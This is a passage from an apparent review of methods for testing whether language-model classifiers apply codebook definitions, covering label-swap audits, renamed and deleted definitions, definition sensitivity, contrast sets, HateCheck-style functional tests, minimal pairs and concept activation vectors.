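| Fact-checking (WiCE) | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from these swaps that models generally give priority to the supplied definition. Whether the results support this depends on what counted as a correct answer, which the paper doesn't state clearly. Three equally common labels allow five wrong assignments. If the researchers scored answers against the original labels, a model that always followed the definitions would have an MCC of about −0.2, averaged over those five. GPT-4's 0.74 would then mean that it mostly kept the labels' usual meanings. If they scored answers against the reassigned labels, −0.2 would instead be the average for a model that ignored the definitions, and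 0.74 would mean that GPT-4 mostly followed them.

One passage suggests that the paper scores answers against the original labels. It says Llama-3 misclassified a text after "neutral" was given another label's definition, but the figure's caption explains that the model chose the name attached to the definition of neutral. That answer is wrong only under the original labels. If so, the swaps changed GPT-4's answers little on e-SNLI and more on the other tasks.

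Another experiment compared correct definitions with completely wrong and slightly wrong ones. In a completely wrong definition, contradiction meant that the second sentence must be true if the premise is. In a slightly wrong definition, entailment meant that the second sentence is possibly, rather than necessarily, true. Many neutral pairs should then count as entailments, but GPT-4's MCC was 0.83 with both the slightly wrong and the correct definitions. If the scores use the original labels, GPT-4 seems to have treated the altered definition as the usual one. Mistral-7B's MCC was higher with the slightly wrong definitions (0.48) than with the correct ones (0.40).

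When given the completely wrong definitions for e-SNLI, GPT-4 detected the conflict and did not answer. The other three models answered anyway, and Llama-3's MCC was only 0.08.

### Meaningless names

Replacing the label names with letters or numbers removes their usual meanings without contradicting the definitions. If a model still labels the texts well, it must be using the definitions or examples in the prompt.

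He and colleagues found that models could use the definitions when the label names were generic. With generic names, their average weighted F1 was 0.57 with a short codebook, 0.52 with a much fuller one, and 0.15 with one labelled example per category but no definitions. The fuller codebook worked better than the short one with the real names but not with generic ones, possibly because its extra notes still used the old names.

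Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) built PolicyBench, a dataset of artificial customer support tickets, for *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*. A typed decision model is a small classifier that returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. The user supplies the options, each with a name and a definition. In PolicyBench, only the definitions contain the rule for choosing between the options. A typical rule is to escalate a ticket if the customer has an Enterprise plan and wants a refund. The options are called "escalate" and "hold", but neither name indicates which tickets the rule covers.

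| Accuracy on PolicyBench | "Escalate" and "hold" | "A" and "B" |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA, a typed decision model | 74.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 87.7% |

Meaningful names reduced accuracy by 12 to 15 points, even though they didn't contradict the definitions. LAYA was also more accurate with the two names swapped (83.6%) than with the correct names. The names seem to have made it rely less on the ticket. With the correct names, 63% of its decisions matched its decision for an empty ticket, compared with 52% with the letters.

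In the first version of PolicyBench, one option had a detailed rule and the other had only "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters changed accuracy, which looked like a bias toward A or B. For LAYA, the effect disappeared when Azizi and colleagues gave both options equally specific definitions, so the model's bias had been toward the more detailed option. A tester who rearranges a codebook could have the same problem if some entries are much longer than others.

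A model that can't do the task at all may also seem unaffected by names. With the names reversed, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same decision for every ticket, so we can't tell from its 50% accuracy whether it was following the names or the definitions.

A renaming test doesn't always require gold labels. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice, with different names but the same definitions, and comparing the probabilities for each definition. If the probabilities differ, the names affect the decision. With a model that returns only a label, a tester could count how many answers switch to a different definition.

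### Deleted definitions

A tester can also keep the names and delete the definitions. If accuracy stays the same, the definitions weren't helping on those texts. Azizi and colleagues did this on 833 texts from one sentiment task and two inference tasks, and compared LAYA with VON, another typed decision model.

| Names | Definitions | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Correct | 84.9% | 85.1% |
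| Usual | Deleted | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Letters | Correct | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Letters | Deleted | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Swapped | Correct | 13.6% | 85.1% |

Deleting the definitions made no measurable difference to LAYA's accuracy, but LAYA was able to use them. When letters replaced the label names (third row), it reached almost 80% accuracy from the definitions alone. The last row shows whether LAYA followed the names or the definitions when the two conflicted. Two of the three tasks have only two labels, so a model that always followed the names would get nearly everything wrong after a swap.

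VON's accuracy is the same for all three kinds of name because its program gives the model only the definitions and uses the names just to report the answer. LAYA's program gives the model each name followed by its definition. Azizi and colleagues removed the names from LAYA's input and added them to VON's, without changing either model's weights. LAYA's accuracy was then 80.7% for all three kinds of name, while VON's was 85.7% with correct names and 22.8% with swapped names.

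This is stronger evidence about the cause than the other swap tests provide, because the researchers could both remove and create the effect. With the names hidden, LAYA lost about 4 points on these ordinary tasks, where the names help, but gained 15 on PolicyBench.

Definitions do help when names leave more to explain. The table gives weighted F1 on the test texts from Mishra and colleagues' three datasets.

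| | Mistral-7B, names only | Mistral-7B, codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, names only | Llama-3.3-70B, codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.652 |
| Political violence | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| Manifestos | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.443 | 0.485 |

The codebook made a clear difference for both models on political violence. For example, the codebook has separate labels for conventional and guerrilla attacks, and the label names alone give little indication that a roadside bomb counts as guerrilla and a gun battle as conventional. On protests, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

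Definitions can also reduce accuracy. On e-SNLI, Mistral-7B's MCC fell from 0.57 without definitions to 0.32 with expert-written ones, but on hate speech it rose from 0.01 to 0.12. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models already have a good idea of entailment from training, and that a definition can interfere with it.

A classifier can have the right concept even if its score doesn't change when the definition is deleted. If a codebook defines "education" in the ordinary way, a model can ignore the definition and still label every text as the annotators would. An unchanged score is more worrying if the codebook has an unusual convention and few test texts depend on it.

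### Reordered entries

Reordering a codebook doesn't change its meaning, so it shouldn't change the classifier's answers. He and colleagues tested this with a short version of their codebook, which had brief definitions, and a fuller one that added worked examples, rules for actions that people had only announced or had stopped, and notes on labels that coders often confuse.

Averaged over four models, macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with only the label names to 0.574 with the short codebook and 0.633 with the fuller one. But on 312 of the texts, reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the answers with the fuller codebook and 25.5% with the short one. The models always chose their most probable output, so random variation in their answers doesn't explain these changes.

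Overall accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%. For a typical model, about 66 of the 312 answers changed, but only about two more were correct. The other changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the order didn't matter.

Suppose a model labels 20 promises of aid as completed aid. If half of those errors disappear when the codebook entries are reordered, a misconception about aid can't fully explain them. Rerunning the classifier with the entries in two or three different orders would show which errors are stable enough to investigate.

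### Training and examples

Halterman and Keith got a higher score by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, but it was still unclear whether the model had learned to apply the codebook. To find out, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models separately on each dataset and repeated the swap test. The table shows the change in each outcome, in percentage points.

| | Mistral-7B: Definition | Mistral-7B: Original | Llama-3.1-8B: Definition | Llama-3.1-8B: Original |
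|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | −3.9 | +10.8 | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Political violence | −0.2 | +29.4 | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Manifestos | −0.1 | +7.8 | +2.0 | +4.6 |

Fine-tuning made all six models more accurate with the intact codebook, but they also kept the original labels more often when the definitions were swapped. Definition adherence rose reliably only for Llama-3.1-8B on manifestos, and it fell for both models on protests. The models seem to have learned mostly which texts go with which label names.

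An early experiment by Halterman and Keith also suggests that fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to apply codebooks in general, because it didn't help with a codebook the model hadn't seen. Training Mistral-7B on protests lowered its score on political violence by 6 to 10 points, and training it on political violence made no difference to its score on protests.

A fine-tuned model that keeps the original mapping between label names and definitions may still have learned the right concept. Its training labels came from people who used the original codebook, so its developers wanted it to keep that mapping. This becomes a problem when a project revises a definition and expects the model to follow the new version. The developers would probably need to relabel the training texts first.

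Labelled examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. For each text to be classified, Mishra and colleagues added the 8 to 20 most similar training texts to the prompt, with their labels. They then swapped the names of two categories in the definitions, in the example labels, or in both. The pairs were protest and rally, assassination and terrorism, and support for welfare and support for environmental protection. The table gives Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the test texts. The original labels count as correct in the first two rows, and the swapped labels count as correct in the last two.

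| Definitions | Labels on the examples | Protests | Political violence | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Original | Swapped | 0.515 | 0.455 | 0.466 |
| Swapped | Original | 0.221 | 0.370 | 0.415 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 0.567 | 0.739 | 0.529 |

The examples clearly mattered, since relabelling them to match the swapped definitions doubled the score on political violence and more than doubled it on protests. The correct codebook only partly made up for swapped examples. The manifesto scores vary less because only about 18% of the manifesto sentences belong to either swapped category, compared with about 87% of the protest reports.

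The contrast was greater when the researchers gave every definition a new name. Mistral-7B scored between 0.02 and 0.03 when the examples kept their original labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when their labels matched the new definitions.

To measure the effect of the familiar names, they replaced these names with neutral identifiers but left the definitions and examples in conflict. On protests, Mistral-7B's score against the definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.48, so the usual meanings of "protest" and "rally" had made the model less likely to follow the definitions. The score rose only from 0.37 to 0.40 on political violence and hardly changed on manifestos. In both cases, the examples seem to have been the main obstacle to following the definitions.

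Adding examples to a prompt also raises accuracy without much help from the definitions. On political violence and manifestos, a program that chose the most common label among the selected examples achieved between 74% and 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from the examples. A project's scores may therefore improve even though the model is no better at applying the codebook. If the project later changes a definition, it also needs to check the labels on its examples.

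### Whether a swap is a fair test

A person given the rearranged codebook would probably suspect a printing error. Labelling the imam's murder as an assassination could be a sensible response to a faulty instruction, and declining to answer, as GPT-4 did, could be even better. A low score on the swap test may therefore partly reflect how readily a model follows strange instructions.

Real projects sometimes use names in unexpected ways. Halterman and Keith give the example of Australia, where the Liberal Party is conservative, so "liberal" could refer to either an ideology or a party. The Crowd Counting Consortium uses "protest" broadly. These definitions still overlap with ordinary usage or have an established local meaning, so attaching the definition of a riot to the name "assassination" is much more extreme.

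Swapping meaningless names is a fairer version of the test. Azizi and colleagues gave the escalation rule first to option B and then to option A, and LAYA's accuracy on PolicyBench changed by only 0.2 points. But on the ordinary tasks, the same model almost always followed the name when a familiar name and a definition disagreed. A model that fails the swap test may therefore still be able to use definitions when no familiar name competes with them.

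The audit by Mishra and colleagues changes each category's name but keeps its content, so it tests whether a model adopts a new mapping, not whether it can apply a new boundary. A model might not label a murder a "threat of violence" after the names change, but still correctly leave strikes out of "protest" when a codebook excludes them. A model could also match an ordinary murder to the Pakistan codebook's renamed assassination entry, but fail to apply that entry's exclusion of drone attacks. To test a boundary, the tester has to replace one plausible definition with another and use texts that the two definitions would label differently.

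Low definition adherence suggests that the model's concept of the label comes largely from sources other than the codebook, such as the label's name, the training data or the examples in the prompt. This isn't a misconception in itself, but the tester can look for misconceptions where the codebook differs from those sources, for instance where it follows a convention that the name doesn't suggest.

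### Results for larger models

Most of the models in these five studies have fewer than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The largest open-weight model is Llama-3.3-70B. Mishra and colleagues tested it and Mistral-7B on 200 texts from each dataset, under a single rearrangement.

| | Mistral-7B: Definition | Mistral-7B: Original | Llama-3.3-70B: Definition | Llama-3.3-70B: Original |
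|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 16.5% | 56.0% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Political violence | 6.0% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Manifestos | 3.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The larger model followed the definitions more often on two of the datasets, but never did so on manifestos. It also kept the original labels more often on political violence and manifestos. It gave fewer answers that matched neither mapping, so the conflict between names and definitions seems to have disrupted it less, though it didn't consistently follow the definitions.

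Llama-3.3-70B did better when only two names changed places. When the researchers swapped the definitions of assassination and terrorism in the political violence data and gave no examples, its weighted F1 against the new labels was 0.56, compared with 0.25 for Mistral-7B. About half of the reports belong to those two categories, so a model that ignored the swap would have got most of that half wrong. Llama-3.3-70B must have followed the new definitions at least some of the time, unless it often confused the two categories anyway.

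The only proprietary model in the five studies is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and its results depend on the unclear scoring rule. Azizi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which renaming the options changed the answers of Jev, a commercial typed decision model released in September 2026, but didn't test Jev. None of the five studies tested a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Such a model might follow a rearranged codebook much more often, or refuse it more often, so a project that uses one should rerun the tests with its own codebook.

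## Changing one condition in a definition or a text

The Global Terrorism Database's definition of assassination includes failed attempts, so it covers a case where militants stab a government minister who survives. A stricter definition that counts only successful attacks would exclude this case. Both are reasonable definitions of the word, so a model given either one has no reason to treat its instructions as mistaken, as it might if names and definitions had been swapped.

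A tester can use this difference by keeping the report and changing the definition's clause about failed attempts, or by keeping the definition and changing the report so that the minister dies. Pairing each version of the definition with each version of the report gives four cases.

| | Definition counts failed attempts | Definition requires a death |
|---|---|---|
| Minister survives | Include | Exclude |
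| Minister dies | Include | Include |

A model that always requires a death, whatever its prompt contains, gets three of the four cases right, and so does a model that always counts attempts. A model can therefore reach 75% accuracy even if the clause has no effect on its answers. Halterman and Keith's exclusion test also combines each version of the text with each version of the codebook, but it uses an arbitrary clause about elephants.

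The same distinction matters for programs that check AI agents' actions against written rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) points out that a failed attempt at an operation can violate a ban on attempting it without violating a ban on completing it.

Changing the text works with any classifier, while changing the definition works only with a prompted one, since a fine-tuned classifier usually doesn't take a definition as input. However, changing the text can't show whether a prompted model got its rule from the prompt or already had it.

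### Definition sensitivity and the paraphrase floor

Mohammadi and colleagues left for future work the definitions on which experts legitimately disagree. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) studied 25 such definitions in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They took them from existing datasets and studies, five for protest and four for each of five other concepts. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts under each definition as INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or INDETERMINATE, the last for texts that lack a fact the definition requires.

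Some labels change whenever the wording of a prompt changes, even if its meaning doesn't. To measure this, the researchers rewrote seven of the definitions twice each without altering their rules, which brought the total to 39 prompts. For two prompts d and d′ and a set of n texts, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = (number of texts with different labels under d and d′) / n

Definition sensitivity is the average of δ over all pairs of competing definitions of a concept. Protest has five definitions, which make 10 pairs, and each other concept has four, which make 6. The paraphrase floor is the average of δ over pairs of wordings of a single definition. The table gives sensitivity first and the floor second, in percent.

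| | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Sensitivity ranged from 2.9 to 61.0% and the floors from 1.4 to 22.2%. Sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor in all 18 comparisons, so the content of the definitions affected the labels. For example, Qwen included 5.5% of the 3,249 protest texts under one definition and 66.1% of them under another.

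The figures depend on the texts as well as the models. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases of protest and assassination, but drew the hate speech texts at random. No model counted more than 3.3% of those texts as hate speech under any definition, so changing a clause could affect few of them. Similarly, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that two models made the same decision on 95% and 96% of random posts, respectively, however detailed their instructions were.

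Part of the paraphrase floor is also randomness. When the researchers reran some of Sonnet's assassination prompts unchanged, 12.2% of the labels differed from the first run, about the same as Sonnet's paraphrase floor for that concept.

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people and four language models to rate news articles for four kinds of bias, varying both the concept in the definition and its length. For example, "linguistic bias" could mean biased word choice or demeaning labels. Changing the concept shifted people's ratings for all four kinds of bias, while a longer explanation of the same concept had a detectable effect for only one. The models' ratings shifted about 1.3 to 4 times as far as people's, except that Llama 3.1 8B's ratings hardly changed with the definition of gender bias. Nobody knows how far the ratings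 should have moved, so a bigger shift isn't necessarily better.

### From whole definitions to single clauses

Competing definitions usually differ in several ways, so definition sensitivity can't show which clause changed a label. Mamaev and colleagues planned to calculate a separate rate for each difference, such as minimum crowd size, but didn't report these rates. They do describe individual texts on which all three models changed their label and cited the relevant clause. In one, about a dozen people outside a high school called for a school board member to resign. The models included this event under ACLED's minimum of three participants and excluded it under another dataset's minimum of 50.

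The two definitions of assassination differ in only one requirement. Changing it altered 25.4% of Gemma's labels, 19.5% of Qwen's and 29.2% of Sonnet's. Qwen's figure is only about 4 percentage points above the paraphrase floor.

This pair also allows a check without gold labels, because any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition, it also included 90.4% to 95.5% under the looser one. For the rest, at least one of the two labels must be wrong.

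In another small change, the 2024 edition of the Crowd Counting Consortium's rules no longer covers labour strikes or the pickets of striking workers.

| Protest texts | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included under the 2021 edition | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| Included under the 2024 edition | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Changed from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE | 264 | 284 | 309 |
| Changed from EXCLUDE to INCLUDE | 10 | 8 | 14 |

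Nearly all the changes between INCLUDE and EXCLUDE were in the expected direction. One was in the label for a report of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. Sonnet moved the most texts from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE, yet its share of included texts fell the least. So a net of about 240 texts must have moved from INDETERMINATE to INCLUDE, which a stricter rule does not explain.

The models could nearly always state the rules. In a comprehension check, the researchers showed them definitions without any texts and asked what each required. On protest and assassination, Gemma and Sonnet each answered 48 of 50 questions correctly and Qwen answered 49. On the other four concepts, Gemma answered 83 of 88 and Qwen 86.

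However, a classifier that can state a rule may not use it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that judges cases against a written rule. It identified the relevant clause at least 91% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

A tester needs gold labels for both versions of a rule to find out whether the right labels changed. For *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with both sets of labels from 50,000 social media posts about opposition between men and women. A policy revision changed the gold labels of 10,000 posts. A tester can check whether a classifier changes its labels on those posts and keeps the same labels on the other 40,000.

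### Why the fake news figure misleads

Sonnet's sensitivity of 61.0% for fake news is the highest in the study. Some of the definitions require facts about the outlet that published a text, but the texts are single-sentence claims, and Sonnet mostly responded by giving every text the same label. The 61.0% therefore doesn't mean that Sonnet judged that share of the texts differently on their merits.

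Sonnet labelled almost every text INDETERMINATE under two of the four definitions and EXCLUDE under a third. Under the fourth, the label depended on how the texts were grouped. Sonnet received them in twelve batches of up to 50, and it labelled every text in four batches INDETERMINATE and every text in the other eight EXCLUDE.

These uniform labels account for the entire figure. The two INDETERMINATE definitions disagree with each other on about 0% of the texts, and each disagrees with the EXCLUDE definition on about 100%. The fourth definition disagrees with the EXCLUDE definition on about 33% and with each INDETERMINATE definition on about 67%. The average across the six pairs of definitions is 61%.

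The floor of 22.2% comes from the same four batches. Sonnet excluded every text under both paraphrases of the fourth definition, so its labels under the original wording differed from those under each paraphrase on a third of the texts, and the two paraphrases produced identical labels. When the researchers reran one of the four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to EXCLUDE. The 600 labels therefore amount to 12 independent observations. The sensitivities of Gemma and Qwen, 17.2% and 14.3%, give a better idea of the effect.

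### Contrast sets

Researchers changed texts to test classifiers well before they changed definitions in prompts. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines the local decision boundary around a text x as all texts within a small distance of x, together with their correct labels. A contrast set is a sample of these texts. Experts normally write them by making small edits to x, and many of the edits change the correct label. The reports of the minister who survives and the minister who dies form a contrast set of two. On some of the paper's ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the edited texts than on the original test sets.

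The paper also proposes a score called contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model labels every text correctly. A low score alone is not evidence of a misconception, because the score is naturally lower than accuracy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will get all four texts in a set right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that the share of pairs a model got entirely right was within 0.008 of the figure predicted from its accuracy alone. Which edit a classifier gets wrong is more informative than the combined score.

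Language models now write contrast sets too. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), researchers used Gemini to edit 1,500 natural language inference examples toward each of the two other labels, producing 3,000 new items. They checked only 10% by hand, which may be too few for other tasks because small edits are hard to get right. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The edits usually worked when they could be any size, but they were far larger than necessary. They failed much more often when the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit.

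### Functional tests

A functional test is a group of short texts that tests one specific ability, such as recognising that a post quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains tests for 29 such abilities, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. The tests revealed serious weaknesses in the classifiers of the time, including two commercial ones. Fine-tuned BERT models got about twice as many cases wrong when the target was women as when it was another protected group.

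*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. A later successor, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), covers languages of Southeast Asia. The researchers translated 655 sentence templates and filled in the names of groups targeted by hate in each country. Three native speakers judged each of the 16,415 resulting texts. The researchers kept a text only if all three gave it the intended label and none found it unnatural or unclear without context. About 17% of the texts failed, even though the templates were meant to be unambiguous.

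Newer models do much better on some of the original tests. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports how often three older models misclassified posts that quote hate speech to challenge it. Averaged over several definitions of hate speech, the error rates were 94% for Llama-3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave similar posts to MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which got 27 of 173 wrong (16%).

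Wang and Song ran all of HateCheck on four current models, each of which had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. They then looked at 421 templates that exist in seven versions, identical except for the group they mention. A group's excess error is

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups

with both rates measured on the same templates. Next, they added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. It lists sex among the protected characteristics but doesn't mention immigration status. The table shows the excess share of hateful sentences that two of the models missed, in percentage points.

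| | Without the definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Women, Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Women, DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Immigrants, Hy4 Preview | 2.9 | 6.7 |

Listing sex as a protected characteristic didn't reliably reduce the gap for women, since both decreases could be due to chance. Leaving out immigrants had a clear effect on Hy4. It missed 13 sentences that it had previously caught, with the explanation that the definition doesn't list immigrants. Hy4 followed the definition as written, but its score fell because HateCheck's gold labels count these sentences as hateful.

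Wang and Song conclude that models obey exclusions strictly but resist inclusions. This broad claim rests on one omitted group and one model's response to it. The gap for women may also have another cause. DeepSeek labelled a threat to murder "that woman" as not hateful, but the same threat against "that trans person" as hateful. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so changing the wording also changed how likely it seemed that the speaker hated the group. This can't explain every case, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

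The models also seem to count severe abuse of anyone as hate speech, which HateCheck doesn't. All four misclassified the same 26 texts, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were unrelated. In 24 of these, the target was an individual or something else that HateCheck's definition doesn't cover, as in "You are human garbage." The models hadn't received that definition in this part of the experiment, so they were using their own idea of hate speech.

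### A minimal pair for each clause

The same approach works for any codebook entry. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one fact.

1. Split the entry into separate conditions. The Pakistan codebook's definition of assassination, an attempt by a non-state group to kill a specific person, has three: an attempt is enough, the attackers don't belong to the state, and they have a particular target.
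2. Collect about 20 reports that meet every condition and that the classifier labels correctly. Without this step, a classifier that never uses the label would appear to ignore every clause.
3. For each condition, edit every report so that only the relevant fact changes. Vary the wording, so that the classifier can't succeed by reacting to one word such as "survived".
4. Make other edits that shouldn't affect the label. Some should change a fact that might tempt the classifier, such as the victim's profession. Others should change something trivial, such as the day of the week, to show how often labels change for no good reason.
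5. Have two people label the edited reports from the codebook without seeing the classifier's answers, and discard any pair on which they disagree.

The results for a hypothetical classifier might look like this.

| Edit to 20 reports | Should the label change? | Labels that changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim survives | No | 1 | Clause obeyed |
| The attackers are soldiers, not militants | Yes | 3 | Clause ignored |
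| The bomb is for a market, not a judge | Yes | 18 | Clause obeyed |
| The victim is a shopkeeper, not a politician | No | 14 | Clause invented |
| The attack is on Tuesday, not Monday | No | 1 | Control |

The classifier seems to apply the label only when the victim is prominent, a condition the definition doesn't mention. Who the attackers are doesn't seem to matter. Twenty pairs are enough to detect an effect this large but not to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 14 changes out of 20 is about 46% to 88%. Removing the politician may also have removed political words such as "party" and "minister", and the classifier may be responding to those words instead. Testing it on reports that are about a politician but don't mention their office would help to distinguish the two explanations.

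With a prompted classifier, the tester should then change the clauses it appears to follow. Suppose the codebook's definition of assassination includes victims who survive, and the tester changes it to require a death. If the classifier still includes survivors, it was applying a concept of assassination it already had, which happened to match the original definition. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, recommend revising one codebook entry at a time and running each version on the same held-out texts, to separate the effects of different revisions.

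In the three hunger strike sentences from He and colleagues, an activist announces, holds or ends the strike. These sentences are a ready-made set for codebooks that distinguish plans from actions. The sentence about holding the strike comes from a news report, and the researchers wrote the other two to illustrate the rule.

### Why a changed clause can work when a swap fails

The models in Mamaev and colleagues' study responded to competing definitions, but in Mishra and colleagues' swap audit, Mistral-7B followed the rearranged definitions about as often as if it had guessed at random. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because definition sensitivity counts any change of label, while definition adherence counts only answers that match the new definitions. On political violence, the swap made Mistral-7B drop many of its original labels without adopting the new ones, which would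 count as high sensitivity.

The tasks also differ. Mamaev and colleagues asked about one concept at a time, and the answers INCLUDE and EXCLUDE aren't tied to any particular concept. In Mishra and colleagues' audit, the model had to choose among 8 to 49 definitions and then report its choice under a misleading name.

That misleading name is probably the most important difference. If a definition of assassination starts to require a death, the model can use its ordinary idea of assassination and also check whether the victim died. After a swap, its ordinary idea leads to the wrong answer. Azizi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this because they kept the model the same. LAYA applied definitions well when the options were called A and B, but when the options had familiar names that conflicted with the definitions, it almost always followed the names.

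Even so, making a small change to a definition while keeping the label's familiar name doesn't always work. GPT-4's score stayed the same when Mohammadi and colleagues loosened the definition of entailment, and listing sex in the definition of hate speech didn't close the gap for women. Such changes may be especially unlikely to work when the model has already learned a strong version of the concept.

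The choice of model also matters. Most models in the swap audits are smaller and older than the two open-weight models in Mamaev and colleagues' study, which have 27 and 31 billion parameters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a revised codebook with clearer definitions and more explicit exclusions raised agreement among three people from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with those people more, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, both in the swap audits, agreed with them less. Some of Tai and Li's codebook revisions also helped one model but not another.

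Reasoning before answering may help, but the evidence is mixed. Sadhu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made verdicts depend on the rule, whereas verdicts did not depend on it for any of the faster classifiers they tested. In the swap test by He and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised the average score of four small models only from 0.08 to 0.15.

None of these studies changed one factor at a time. A more direct test would add the requirement that someone died to one definition and present that definition under three names, "assassination", "Label 1" and "riot", with the same texts and answer options. If a model applied the requirement under the first two names but not under "riot", the cause would be the conflict between the requirement and the name. If it failed under all three, the problem would be that it can't apply the requirement at all.

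## Measuring which concepts drive a label inside the model

If a classifier keeps flagging posts in which people describe being mistreated, a moderation team may suspect that it treats negative emotion as abuse. The team can test this without access to the model's internals by making minimal edits to the text. If the team has the model's weights, it can also examine the numbers the model computes between reading a post and choosing a label. These may show whether negative emotion pushes the classifier's answer toward "abuse". The team can't examine these numbers in a commercial model that returns only text.

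### Activations, gradients and concept vectors

A language model processes a text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. BERT and RoBERTa add a marker to the start of every text, and classifiers built on them usually use the marker's activations, which come to represent the whole text, to choose a label. In the last step, the classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The gradient of a logit is how fast the logit would change if each activation increased slightly while the others stayed the same.

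In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how a concept that people can name affects a label. Their example was the effect of stripes on the label "zebra" in an image classifier. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes the procedure, which works as follows for text.

1. Collect texts that show the concept, such as sentences with negative emotion, and a random sample of other texts.
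2. Run both groups through the model and record their activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is at right angles to the boundary and points toward the concept texts. A simpler version subtracts the average activations of the random texts from those of the concept texts.
4. For each text x in a test set, multiply the gradient of the label's logit h by the vector: S(x) = ∇h(x) · v. If S(x) is positive, a tiny step along the vector raises the logit.
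5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of test texts for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average (2, 3) on texts with negative emotion and (1, 1) on random texts, so the simpler method gives v = (1, 2).

| Text | Gradient of the "abuse" logit | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 |
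| 4 | (0.4, −0.5) | −0.6 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Wenkmann and Garreau give 0.5 as the neutral value, which a random direction should produce on average. The score does not depend on the size of each effect, so it would still be 0.75 if the first three values were 0.01. If the layers after the chosen one only compute a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every text, so the score for a single vector can only be 0 or 1.

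### When a relevant concept becomes a misconception

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, distinguish two ways a concept can be tied to a label. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text with the concept gets the label, and globally necessary if every text with the label has the concept. If C is the set of texts that contain the concept and M is the set of texts the classifier gives the label, the concept is sufficient for the classifier's label when C lies inside M and necessary when M lies inside C.

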